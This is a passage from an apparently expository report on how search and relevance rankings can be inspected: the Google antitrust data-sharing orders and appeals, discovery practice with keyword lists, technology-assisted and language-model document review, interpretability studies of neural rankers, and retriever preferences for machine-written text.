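Durrett, replying for the plaintiffs, called the claim of reverse engineering misleading. He argued that copying some of Google's technologies is not the same as copying Google Search. He said a language model trained to imitate the ranking would be a black box, so its owner could match some of Google's outputs without learning which components produced them. Durrett also noted that Allan had not claimed that such a copy would work as well as the original.

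Durrett's argument is a good answer to the fear that rivals would learn Google's engineering secrets, but it is less reassuring about manipulation, because a page owner can test drafts on a reasonably accurate copy without understanding how the copy works.

### What the court ordered Google to share

The September 2025 opinion required Google to share some search data with approved competitors and rejected several broader requests.

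| Data | Must Google share it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of indexed pages, duplicates, crawl dates, spam scores and device type | Yes, once | Helps rivals build their own index |
| User data behind Glue, a log of queries, results, clicks and other behaviour | Yes, at least twice | Google's unlawful contracts helped it collect so much |
| User data used to train RankEmbed | Yes, at least twice | Same reason |
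| Quality scores | No | They come mostly from other sources |
| Popularity scores | No | Too little evidence on how far they depend on user data |
| Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things | No | Not built directly from user data |
| User data used to train Gemini models | No | No evidence that it gave Google's AI products an advantage |

Judge Amit Mehta compared a top-level signal to a pyramid that may have user data at the bottom but contains more of Google's own engineering at each higher level. He ordered Google to share some of the underlying data, but not the higher levels. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered that December, exempts algorithms, ranking signals and trained language models from this requirement.

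Mehta called Google's fear that rivals would copy its search engine overstated. Allan had testified that he was asking whether rivals could improve their engines, not whether they could match Google's, and that copying all the components would be "a long slog". Rivals would also need their own models and infrastructure, and privacy protection would remove some of the data. Mehta contrasted this with the Microsoft antitrust case, in which a court had refused to order disclosures that might have let competitors clone Windows.

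Another part of the judgment, which deals more directly with copying from results, lets approved competitors license Google's ranked results for up to 40% of their US queries in the first year, with the share falling over five years. This could give them far more than a few hundred query-and-result pairs. But the queries must come from human users, so a rival can't generate millions of them to map the ranking. Google may also keep its usual restrictions on scraping and indexing the results.

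None of this makes the ranking public. In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the judgment, Mehta required competitors to meet security standards, pose no risk to national security, show a plan to compete and renew their certification every year. Under their licence, they may not share or sell the datasets without permission. A page owner whose site disappears from Google gets no right to see its spam score, and researchers studying bias get no access either. The case was about competition, so the court chose data that would help rivals rather than explain results.

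### The appeals in Washington and Europe

PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026) reports that Google filed its notice of appeal on January 16, 2026. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, the company said that sharing search data would put Americans' privacy at risk and discourage competitors from building their own products.

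In May, Mehta refused to pause the data sharing during the appeal because the sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google can ask again once a competitor is lined up for access (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026).

The government has appealed too. It wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026. The court had not scheduled one when the government filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on October 21.

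A separate European Union order requires Google to share anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with other search engines from January 2027 (Davison, 2026, *Europe requires Google to share data*). The main dispute is about unusual queries. They are valuable to rivals, which rarely see them, but they can also identify people. A search about a rare disease from a small town may reveal who made it, even without a name.

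At the US hearing, a privacy expert said that Google's filters had removed 99% of queries from data it had already shared in Europe. The new order rejects a filter that would have removed more than 90% of unique queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). It also gives AI chatbots access and requires daily records for five years. Google has appealed, arguing that the data would not be anonymous enough (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). If the appeal fails, competitors in Europe will be able to test Nayak's claim with far more than a few hundred examples.

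## Legal discovery: negotiated keyword lists and learned document review

A person who sues a company can challenge how the company searches its own files, whereas page owners can't make Google justify a ranking. In US civil cases, each side must hand over documents that the other asks for, a duty called discovery. Mondaq's *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable* summarises the federal rule as covering material that is relevant, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged. Privileged material includes confidential legal advice, for example. The side that holds the documents, called the producing party, runs the search, and the requesting party sees only what the search finds. The producing party may be happy to miss the documents that would hurt it most.

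### Negotiating a list of words

One common method is to search with a keyword list that the two sides negotiate. The search returns every document that meets a condition, such as containing both "promotion" and an employee's name, rather than ranking documents as BM25 does. Lawyers then read the results.

Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out the steps for choosing search words in a large case against chicken producers. The producing party proposes words, including known synonyms and common spellings, and the requesting party has 12 days to suggest changes. If the producing party objects to a word, it must support the objection, for example by estimating how many irrelevant documents the word would add. The requesting party gets one more chance to propose words after the first documents arrive.

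The order also included questions about how each party's search software works, because small settings change what a keyword list finds. The questions included which common words the software ignores, how it handles misspellings, and whether a search for one word within five words of another also finds them in reverse order. An opponent who has the list and these answers can read the whole search rule, which meets the most demanding of the three levels of legibility.

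Lawyers can't see the vocabulary in the other side's files. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, compared the way lawyers often choose keywords to the children's card game Go Fish, in which players ask for cards without seeing the other hand. Broad keywords also return many irrelevant documents. In *Da Silva Moore*, a sex discrimination suit against the public relations firm MSL and its parent company, "training" alone produced 165,208 hits in a collection of about three million emails.

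### What the lawyers in the 1985 study missed

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how many relevant documents keyword searches miss. They studied just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that lawyers were using to defend a company in a large lawsuit. Two of the lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had over 75% of the relevant documents.

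Blair and Maron then took random samples from the parts of the remaining collection where they expected to find more relevant documents. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing that their searches had missed them. For the 40 requests that the researchers measured, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents, a share known as recall. That figure was a maximum, because the unsampled parts could also contain relevant documents.

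The lawyers had no obvious reason to suspect that their searches were incomplete. On average, 79% of the documents they received were relevant, but they couldn't tell from these how many other relevant documents existed. For one request, every document the search returned was relevant, but these made up less than 3% of the relevant documents in the collection.

The main problem was vocabulary. To find documents about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" along with the names involved. People who criticised what had happened tended to write "accident", but those involved, and perhaps to blame, wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The people who wrote the documents thus influenced a search made long afterwards, probably without meaning to. In another case, a device that the lawyers knew by one name had four others, including "Roman circle method" and "air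 truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing such names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

Narrowing a search made things worse. Suppose a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each of five words, and each word has a 70% chance of appearing in a relevant document. A search that requires all five then finds a given relevant document with probability

$$(0.7\times0.7)^5\approx0.028$$

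or less than 3%. Blair and Maron's calculation treats the words as independent. Words on the same subject tend to occur together, so real searches should do better than this, but each added condition can still only remove documents.

The study covered one lawsuit and a system from the 1980s. An embedding model would probably place "accident" near "unfortunate situation", though it might do no better with "air truck". The study is stronger evidence about what people can learn from reading a search. Anyone could read these searches and explain why they had returned a document, but the people who wrote them were wrong about what they had missed. Finding that out required looking at documents the searches had not returned.

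### Learning relevance from lawyers' examples

In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers mark a set of example documents, called the seed set, as relevant or irrelevant. Software learns from these examples and scores the other documents, often from 0 to 100, and the lawyers correct it over several rounds. They can then choose a score below which nobody reads the documents. In a newer version, continuous active learning, the software keeps suggesting documents and learning from each decision, which makes the seed set less important.

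Andrew Peck, the magistrate judge in Da Silva Moore, believed his opinion was the first to approve learned document review, which he had already recommended in a magazine article. In the opinion, he cites research in which human reviewers agreed with each other only about 70% to 75% of the time, and argues that many lawyers are wrong to treat having people read everything as the gold standard.

MSL's lawyers built their seed set from a random sample of 2,399 emails and from keyword search results, including 4,000 documents they reviewed from searches for words the plaintiffs had suggested. They volunteered to show the plaintiffs every example that wasn't privileged, including the ones they had marked irrelevant. Peck had said at an earlier hearing that they would have to do this, but in his written opinion he only recommended that lawyers in later cases be willing to discuss it. The examples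 marked irrelevant could reveal, for instance, that a lawyer was teaching the model to ignore emails about pay.

MSL also wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, which it expected to cost $200,000. Peck refused to approve a cut-off before anyone knew what lay below it. He accepted a plan in which the lawyers would run seven rounds of training, then read a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents and show it to the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs complained that the plan did not specify how many relevant documents would be acceptable in the sample. Peck replied that this was a question for later, since one highly damaging document might require retraining, while several that added nothing new might not matter.

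When Peck (2015) ruled in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale S.A.*, courts already routinely allowed a producing party to use TAR but disagreed about whether the party had to reveal its training examples. Peck left that question open because the two mining companies had agreed to share the documents they used to check the model. He suggested that a requesting party could instead rely on recall estimates, look for gaps in what it received, and examine samples of the discarded documents. He also said courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review. Blair and Maron's results support this last point, since a keyword search can do badly without anyone noticing.

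The agreement did not settle everything, and Peck appointed Maura Grossman, a lawyer whose research he had cited in favour of TAR, to help with disputes about the method. Rio Tinto objected, and Peck explained the appointment in a later opinion in the same case.

Peck (2016), in *Hyles v. City of New York*, then had to decide whether a requesting party could force its opponent to use TAR. Pauline Hyles, who was suing the city for discrimination, wanted it to use TAR instead of keywords. Peck agreed that TAR was generally cheaper and better, but ruled that the city could choose its own method, as long as the search was reasonable and proportional. If Hyles later showed that the results were deficient, the city might have to search again. The requesting party therefore has to prove that the search missed documents, without being able to see the files that were searched.

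### Testing the discarded documents

An elusion test estimates how many relevant documents a review has missed by sampling the ones it discarded. Suppose a review finds 18,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000. Lawyers read a random sample of 2,400 from the discards and find 12 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.5%. The estimates are then

$$\text{missed}\approx0.005\times900{,}000=4{,}500$$

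$$\text{recall}\approx\frac{18{,}000}{18{,}000+4{,}500}=80\%$$

The result is less precise than it looks because it depends on only 12 documents. With so few, the true elusion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.26% to 0.87%, which puts recall between 70% and 89%. A disagreement over whether three or four of the 12 are relevant would also change the estimate noticeably.

Gilbert's order in the chicken case contains a more thorough test, which applies to manual review as well as TAR. For a review that uses TAR, a lawyer who knows the case reads a sample of 3,000 documents from three groups without being told how anyone classified them earlier. The group sizes and results below are invented, but the sample sizes and method come from the order.

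| Group | Documents in group | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review marked relevant | 20,000 | 500 | 450 | 18,000 |
| A person read and rejected | 100,000 | 500 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Software excluded unread | 900,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 4,500 |

Recall is 18,000 divided by the total of 23,500, or 77%. It is lower than in the simpler test because this one also counts human reviewers' mistakes. Under the order, recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review, but it is not a pass mark. The two sides must also consider whether the missed documents contain anything new, and the producing party must hand over the relevant ones found in the sample, unless they are privileged.

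The order requires less information about the training. A party that uses TAR must name the software and its vendor, describe in general terms how it will train the model and which sources it will exclude, and explain its quality checks. It does not have to disclose its training examples. The requesting party can propose its own examples, but the producing party may reject them unless the court or Grossman, who oversaw disputes in this case too, decides otherwise.

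### What a good recall figure can hide

The test in the chicken case begins after any keyword search has reduced the collection, and rests on the assumption that the reduced collection is adequate. If the keywords let through only 60% of the relevant documents and the review then finds 77% of those, the whole process finds about 46%. Gilbert's order partly addresses this by letting the requesting party ask for a few employees' email to go to the model without keyword filtering.

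A narrow idea of relevance is harder to detect. Suppose the producing party's lawyers consider general emails about pay irrelevant to a discrimination case and train the model accordingly. If the lawyer who judges the test sample takes the same view, those emails won't count as missed and recall will look fine, even if that lawyer can't see the earlier classifications. The requesting party won't see the emails either, because it receives only the missed documents that the lawyer considers relevant.

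MSL's approach of showing the other side the irrelevant documents as well would expose this problem and could also reveal honest mistakes. Peck mentions a case between Bridgestone and IBM in which the parties found that some seed documents marked irrelevant were in fact relevant. In discovery, the party with the motive to slant the model also trains it, whereas someone who wants to slant a web search model through its examples usually has to tamper with another company's training data.

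The producing party also normally proposes the cut-off. Peck gave the example of a system in which documents scoring above 50 make up a fifth of the collection but include 97% of the relevant ones. Lawyers might discard everything below 15 and decide whether the documents in between are worth the cost of reading. A few damaging emails with unusual wording could easily fall in that range, and leaving them unread would hardly affect recall.

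### Review by language models

A language model can review documents without a seed set. Lawyers write a prompt that describes the case and what counts as relevant, and the model applies it to each document. Price is one attraction. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 responses that priced both methods put language-model review in a lower price band than review by lawyers on site. The survey did not compare accuracy.

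In Schulte v. LinkedIn, an antitrust case in California, LinkedIn used a tool called Relativity aiR to make the final relevance decisions on 204,444 documents, and people checked samples from each category. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that in June 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler rejected three demands from the plaintiffs. They wanted her to stop LinkedIn from filtering documents with 25 search strings before the model reviewed them, to have the model review the complete files of 19 people, and to make LinkedIn disclose its error figures, including elusion estimates.

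Beeler found that the plaintiffs had not shown what was wrong with particular search strings, and that several terabytes of files would be too much even for a model to review. She treated the third demand as "discovery on discovery", which requires evidence of a "specific deficiency" in what the other side has produced, according to New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026). But an elusion test is one of the best ways to find such a deficiency, and only LinkedIn had the discarded documents needed to run one. The plaintiffs would have to find gaps in other ways, such as noticing that replies were missing from an email thread.

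DLA Piper (2026), the law firm where Peck now works, calls this the first federal decision to accept a language model in that role. The decision is weak evidence that the model performed well, because the plaintiffs never challenged LinkedIn's use of it and the ruling kept private the figures that might have shown its accuracy. A British tribunal was more cautious in December 2025. According to ComplexDiscovery, the tribunal in Gormsen v. Meta neither required nor banned AI-assisted review. It considered such review acceptable as a help to human reviewers but doubted that language models would work well in such a complex case.

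Two days after Beeler's ruling, another judge in the same district ordered more disclosure in a dispute between the Federal Trade Commission and Uber. Uber had used conventional TAR, and the judge told it to hand over a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had marked irrelevant. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, suggest the difference may depend on whether the parties had already agreed what to disclose. In the LinkedIn case, an existing order required the parties to disclose only that they were using TAR.

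### Who gets to see the prompt?

A prompt can narrow a search as effectively as biased examples can. In a pay discrimination case, an instruction to include documents about pay only if they name a plaintiff would exclude a spreadsheet comparing the salaries of men and women across the company. An opponent who saw that instruction could object to it immediately, but would find it harder to object to a model trained on thousands of decisions. Even so, the opponent can't tell from the prompt how the model will apply it to an ambiguous email, so the discarded documents still need testing.

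Relativity aiR also gives a written reason for each decision and an argument against it. These explanations might help an opponent find mistakes, although a model's explanation may not match what produced its decision. Berman and colleagues say it is still unclear whether courts will order parties to disclose the prompts or these explanations. They advise lawyers to treat prompts as attorney work product, meaning material prepared for a case and usually shielded from the other side.

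In James v. Cerebras, a copyright case about the training of language models, the parties agreed in July 2026 to disclose much more. A party that uses AI to decide what to produce must disclose all its prompts and the model and version it used, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). The party must also report any change to a prompt within three business days. Proprietary prompts are exempt, but the other side's lawyers can still inspect them. Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, stresses that the court did not impose these terms and says she would never have agreed to them.

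The agreement also expects an elusion rate of no more than 3%. This limit can be easy to meet because relevant documents are often rare, although Twigger considers it demanding. In the earlier example with 900,000 discarded documents, an elusion rate of 3% would mean 27,000 missed documents and a recall of 40%. A review that discarded the whole collection would also pass, since at most 2.5% of the collection was relevant. The Cerebras agreement also requires the parties to report recall, so the other side would notice such a failure, but the obligation to discuss corrections depends on the elusion rate.

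Expert witnesses may have less protection for their prompts. In an environmental case against Shell, the historian Naomi Oreskes used AI tools to choose which of the documents Shell had handed over to study closely. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) explains that a magistrate judge considered this selection part of Oreskes's method, which the other side is entitled to examine. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) reports that the judge ordered the plaintiff in May 2026 to hand over the prompts, but the district court paused the order while it considered an objection.

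A district judge has since taken the same view, apparently in the same case. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that the judge ruled that the prompts an expert's team used to choose her documents are part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts, so even with a full right to see them, the other side could not reconstruct exactly how the team chose the documents.

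## Opening a learned ranker: what researchers with the weights can read

Academic researchers, like Google's engineers with DeepRank, have tried to explain learned rankers in familiar terms. They work with smaller models whose weights anyone can download. Many of their explanations sound plausible, but a better test of an explanation is whether it predicts the effects of editing the model or the text.

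### Finding BM25 inside a reranker

*Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) analyzes the internal workings of a 12-layer reranker from the MiniLM family. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates how much information to take from each of the others, an amount called attention. The model computes the relevance score from the first position in the input, which gathers information from the rest.

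To find the heads that register a match, the researchers made pairs of documents that differ in one respect. They started from "Quebec is a small city in Canada" and added either "Quebec", an exact match with the query, or "Toronto", a related word. They then used a method called path patching:

1. Run the model on the original document and record the output of every component.
2. Do the same for the altered document.
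3. Run the original again with one head's output replaced by its output for the altered document. Hold everything else fixed except one later component, which recalculates.
4. Put that component's new output into another run of the original, and measure how far the score moves.

If the score changes, the head passes information about the added word to the later component. The researchers started at the final score and worked backwards.

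Four heads in a late layer contributed most to the score, and they were the same four for exact and related words. One drew mainly on the rarest word in the query, and its attention had a correlation of 0.88 with the word's rarity. Another drew on common words. Thirteen heads, mostly in earlier layers, matched query words to document words, and their attention tended to be higher between words of similar meaning. Adding up a query word's attention across the document gives a "soft" term frequency, in which "Toronto" counts a little towards "Quebec".

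These heads also showed saturation. The researchers wrote documents that referred to the subject only by pronouns, then replaced the pronouns with its name one sentence at a time. In most of the matching heads, attention jumped at the first occurrence of the name and barely rose after that. The evidence on length is less clear, because irrelevant extra sentences increased attention in these heads but lowered the final score. Later parts of the model must therefore somehow separate length from matching.

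The model stored word rarity elsewhere, in the table that gives each token its starting vector. The researchers split this table into components, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. The first component gives each token a number that had a correlation of −0.71 with inverse document frequency, so rarer words tend to have lower numbers.

They then edited that number. For the query "computer science department number", one test document repeated only "computer" and another only "science". Making "computer" look rarer raised the first document's score, and making the word look more common lowered it. Larger edits mostly had larger effects, though this reversed slightly at some sizes.

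The explanation predicted the direction of an edit's effect, but only on artificial documents. It also suggests that anyone who holds the weights, such as an operator or supplier, might be able to make a brand name count for more in every query that contains it by changing one entry in this component.

### How much of the score the formula captures

Lu and colleagues summed up their account in a formula that predicts the reranker's score:

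$$\hat s=s_0+\sum_i\left(a_iR_i+b_iM_i+c_iR_iM_i\right)$$

For the query's i-th word, $R_i$ is the rarity number with its sign reversed, and $M_i$ is the word's matching score, a weighted sum over the 13 heads. The product $R_iM_i$ corresponds to rarity times term frequency in BM25. The researchers fitted the remaining numbers separately for each query length, using queries from 12 collections and BM25's top ten documents for each query.

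| Measure | New formula | BM25 | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the model's scores (median) | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Correlation with the model's order (median) | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Average nDCG@10 (the model itself: 0.510) | 0.451 | 0.527 | 0.350 |

A correlation of 0.84 means that the formula accounts for about 70% of the variation in the scores, which is a lot for something so simple and far more than BM25 does. But the formula can't replace the model, because the matching scores it uses come from running the model.

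The paper also reports that the formula keeps 88% of the model's nDCG@10, but random inputs keep 69% because there are only ten candidates to reorder. The model itself did slightly worse than BM25 on this test, so the test is a poor measure of how much ranking quality the simplification loses. The researchers add that other word-matching formulas might fit just as well, and that they did not examine large parts of the network.

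Later work supports the claim about matching heads more than it supports the complete formula. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) examined three rerankers in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* and found heads that specialise in matching. Heads in the early and middle layers link occurrences of the same word, and those in the last layers link words with related meanings. But the three models build their scores differently, and the MiniLM model seems to rely on signs that a passage is irrelevant rather than signs that it is relevant.

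van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, repeated an earlier experiment on TAS-B, a dense retriever. They found three heads that track term frequency, where the original study had found four. The same heads had the opposite effect when the added word came at the start of the document instead of the end, and scores did not rise consistently as the researchers added more copies. Both studies used the 100 queries on which an added word changed the score most, so the effect may be weaker on ordinary queries.

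Path patching requires the model's weights and all its internal activations, the outputs of its components as it runs. It also takes so many runs that Vast and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) applies related methods to larger language models and finds components that the models need in order to rank documents, but this doesn't supply a formula for the score.

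Researchers who can't see inside a model can still compare rankings. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) reports that three language-model rerankers agreed only weakly with BM25 (rank correlations of 0.19 to 0.41). Weak agreement doesn't rule out a BM25-like mechanism, since MiniLM's rankings also agreed only moderately with BM25.

### Splitting embeddings into readable features

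A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a short list of active features, chosen from thousands, and then rebuilds the embedding from them:

$$z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is the original embedding, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The rebuilt embedding $\hat x$ should be as close to x as possible. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what those texts have in common.

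*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) did this for SimLM, and *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024) did it for BGE. The table shows how well search worked with the rebuilt embeddings, measured by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 if the first relevant result is in first place, 0.5 if it is in second place, and so on.

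| Model and collection | Original embedding | 32 active features | 128 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLM, MS MARCO | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.371 |
| BGE, MS MARCO | 0.361 | 0.298 | 0.346 |
| BGE, other collections | 0.370 | 0.255 | 0.341 |

Keeping more features preserves the ranking better but makes each feature harder to understand. Park and colleagues showed a language model nine passages that activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 86% of the time with 32 active features and 76% with 128.

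People could also use the descriptions to follow the ranking. Annotators who saw a query, two passages and their features correctly said which passage SimLM ranked higher in over 90% of cases. Because they could also use the passages and the strength of each feature, the result doesn't show how much the descriptions themselves helped.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, ranked medical texts directly by the features, so each score can be split into named parts. For a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life, the "quality of life" feature had a strength of 0.581 in the query and 0.514 in the top passage, which added 0.581 × 0.514, or 0.30, to their similarity. The "kidney stones" feature added another 0.24.

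The same method can help explain a failure. One query asked what laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth, while one containing the answer ranked twenty-third. Features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance favoured the wrong passage, and one for "infant health" favoured the right one. But these four features made up only 53% of the wrong passage's score and 35% of the right one's, leaving much of each score unexplained.

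The method needs only the final embeddings. Bouchacourt and Brison also applied it to a Gemini embedding model whose weights Google keeps private, so customers can try it. However, it explains a new ranker built on those embeddings. When that ranker used 256 active features and was trained on relevance labels, nDCG@10 rose from 0.528 to 0.599 on the collection used for training, but fell from 0.329 to 0.264 on biology questions from outside that collection.

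*Latent Terms* avoids some of this loss by extracting features from every token and using BM25 to rank documents by those features. Across 15 collections, this raised average nDCG@10 from 0.415 to 0.474 for Contriever and from 0.521 to 0.526 for Nomic, a stronger model. It lowered the score from 0.547 to 0.500 for a third model, which keeps a separate vector for each token. About a third of the features stood for plain words such as "bridge", and most of the others for broad topics such as archaeology. The method needs the model's output for each token, so it won't work with a service that returns only one embedding per text.

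### Do the features respond to edits as their names suggest?

A feature's name can be misleading. Kang and colleagues found that one of the strongest features for a passage about divorce lawyers' fees was described as "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". An operator who turned it up to promote legal advice might also promote pages about tennis.

Bouchacourt and Brison tested the names by asking a language model to predict, from a description alone, whether a feature would be active in a new text. With BGE, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.44 on the training collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 on the others. Five medical experts, judging together, got 27 of 30 cases right, but the researchers had drawn the features for that test from the 60 with the best scores.

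Kang and colleagues edited the features by strengthening the query's most active feature in the relevant documents. Those documents rose, eventually to first place for every query. Bouchacourt and Brison call this test closed-loop, because the researchers used the relevant documents both to choose what to strengthen and to measure the gain. An operator doesn't know in advance which documents are relevant. In a more realistic example, strengthening a feature for jobs in a question about the purpose of university raised the number of job-related results in the top five from two to three. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a feature edit may not have the intended effect.

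Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They identified features that changed when extra text improved a query, then shifted the model's internal state for new queries in the same direction without changing the queries' words. On the web queries of TREC-DL 2019, nDCG@10 rose from 0.584 to 0.591 with the smallest Qwen3 embedding model and from 0.594 to 0.609 with SimLM. The gains were small but occurred on most measures. The researchers had chosen the settings on separate queries. The method needs access to the model's internal layers.

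### SPLADE: real words with strange weights

SPLADE doesn't need an autoencoder, because its weights already belong to words and word pieces. The score is

$$s(q,d)=\sum_j w_j(q)\,w_j(d)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of vocabulary entry j. Having readable weights does not mean worse ranking than BM25, since SPLADE-v3 averaged 0.502 on the same 15 collections, compared with 0.419 for BM25. It was a little behind Nomic's 0.521.

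SPLADE's output is hard to interpret because some of the words make no sense. SPLADE adds words that the text doesn't contain to find synonyms, but *Understanding Wacky Weights* (Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff, 2026) shows that it also adds unrelated names, punctuation and function words. In an example the paper cites, the query "androgen receptor define" received weights of 70 for "is" and 68 for a comma. Some names appear to stand for whole topics, such as "Pedro" for subjects connected to Latin America.

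To test whether these entries matter, Polyakov and colleagues deleted them from queries. Removing up to 1,000 of the strangest entries did no more harm than removing random ones. Removing many more of them considerably worsened SPLADE-v3's results on MS MARCO, the collection it was trained on, but mostly made no special difference on other collections. They suspect that the model uses these entries to encode patterns specific to its training data.

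Deleting a weight in SPLADE therefore removes that word's contribution to the score and nothing else, so researchers can predict the effect exactly. The effect of rewriting a page is harder to predict because the network reads the whole text before it assigns weights, and a new sentence can change the weights of words already there. The writer has to run the model again to find the new score.

### Preferences for short, early and literal matches

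Researchers can also test a model without opening it, by editing one property of a document at a time and comparing only the scores or rankings. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, found that models such as Contriever and Dragon+ favour short documents, relevant text near the start, repeated names and exact words from the query. When a document without the answer combined several of these properties, the models chose the document with the answer over it less than 10% of the time.

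The preference for early text can change with the training data. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models on documents with the relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end. The models came to favour whichever position held the relevant passage in their training data. Training on a balanced mixture reduced their sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%, while average ranking quality remained competitive. A model's supplier can therefore favour one style of page through its training data without noticing.

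### Do retrievers prefer machine-written text?

Several studies report that neural retrievers rank text written by language models above human-written text with the same meaning. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes this to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. On this account, retrievers overrate predictable text, which is what language models write.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, checked how general the preference is by testing 13 retrievers on 14 test sets in which human-written passages have machine-written counterparts. They measured the share of the top five results written by people minus the share written by machines, giving higher positions more weight. A value of −0.34, one of the largest they found, means that the weighted share was 67% for machine text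 and 33% for human text.

The five retrievers trained mainly on queries with labelled relevant passages favoured machine text in all 70 combinations of model and test set, though a few of the differences were too small to be reliable. The other eight, including general-purpose embedding models such as BGE, showed no consistent preference. On MS MARCO, Contriever favoured human text by 0.28.

The researchers then used labelled MS MARCO data to train three of the models that had shown no consistent preference. Afterwards, these models favoured machine text in 38 of 42 cases. Training made the preference more uniform but not always stronger, although the paper describes a consistent shift towards machine text. On HotpotQA, for example, Contriever's existing preference for machine text almost disappeared, going from −0.273 to −0.004. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense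 Retrieval* (2026) also connects the preference to training.

Huang and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour machine text because it shares stylistic traits with passages labelled relevant. In MS MARCO, those passages are more predictable than the rest and use slightly more specific words, and machine text has both traits. Predictability alone had a correlation of about −0.03 with the retrievers' scores, which is far too weak to explain a ranking. It could matter more between two versions of the same passage, where the subject is the same.

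Their best evidence comes from changing the training. When they took the wrong answers only from passages labelled relevant to other queries, so that right and wrong answers had a similar style, the average preference shrank to −0.023, compared with −0.109 when the wrong answers came from the wider collection. This is what we would expect if the explanation is right. But the fairer model also ranked results less accurately.

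An operator can also adjust a finished model, as long as it can change the stored embeddings. Huang and colleagues averaged the difference between machine and human versions of the same passages to get a direction n of length 1, then removed that direction from each passage's embedding v:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot n)\,n$$

On five of the test sets, this reduced the average preference to between 10% and 67% of its original size, depending on the model.

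Keyword search isn't necessarily neutral either. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that term-based methods have varied in how they rank human text relative to machine text.

All these preferences help some authors who aren't trying to manipulate rankings. A company that has a language model tidy up its product pages may outrank a hobbyist who knows more but writes less predictably, and a news story that opens with the main fact may rank above an essay that builds up to it. Once the preferences are public, anyone can use them by shortening a page, moving the answer to the top, repeating the product's name and having a language model rewrite the text. None of these changes requires access to the weights, and they can look like ordinary good editing, which makes them hard for an operator to penalise.

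## Auditing search from outside: repeated queries and disclosure rules

Outsiders can audit how a live search engine behaves when it ranks pages by sending it queries under controlled conditions and comparing the results. This doesn't require access to the engine's weights or a court order, which most outsiders lack.

### Scripted users and matched queries

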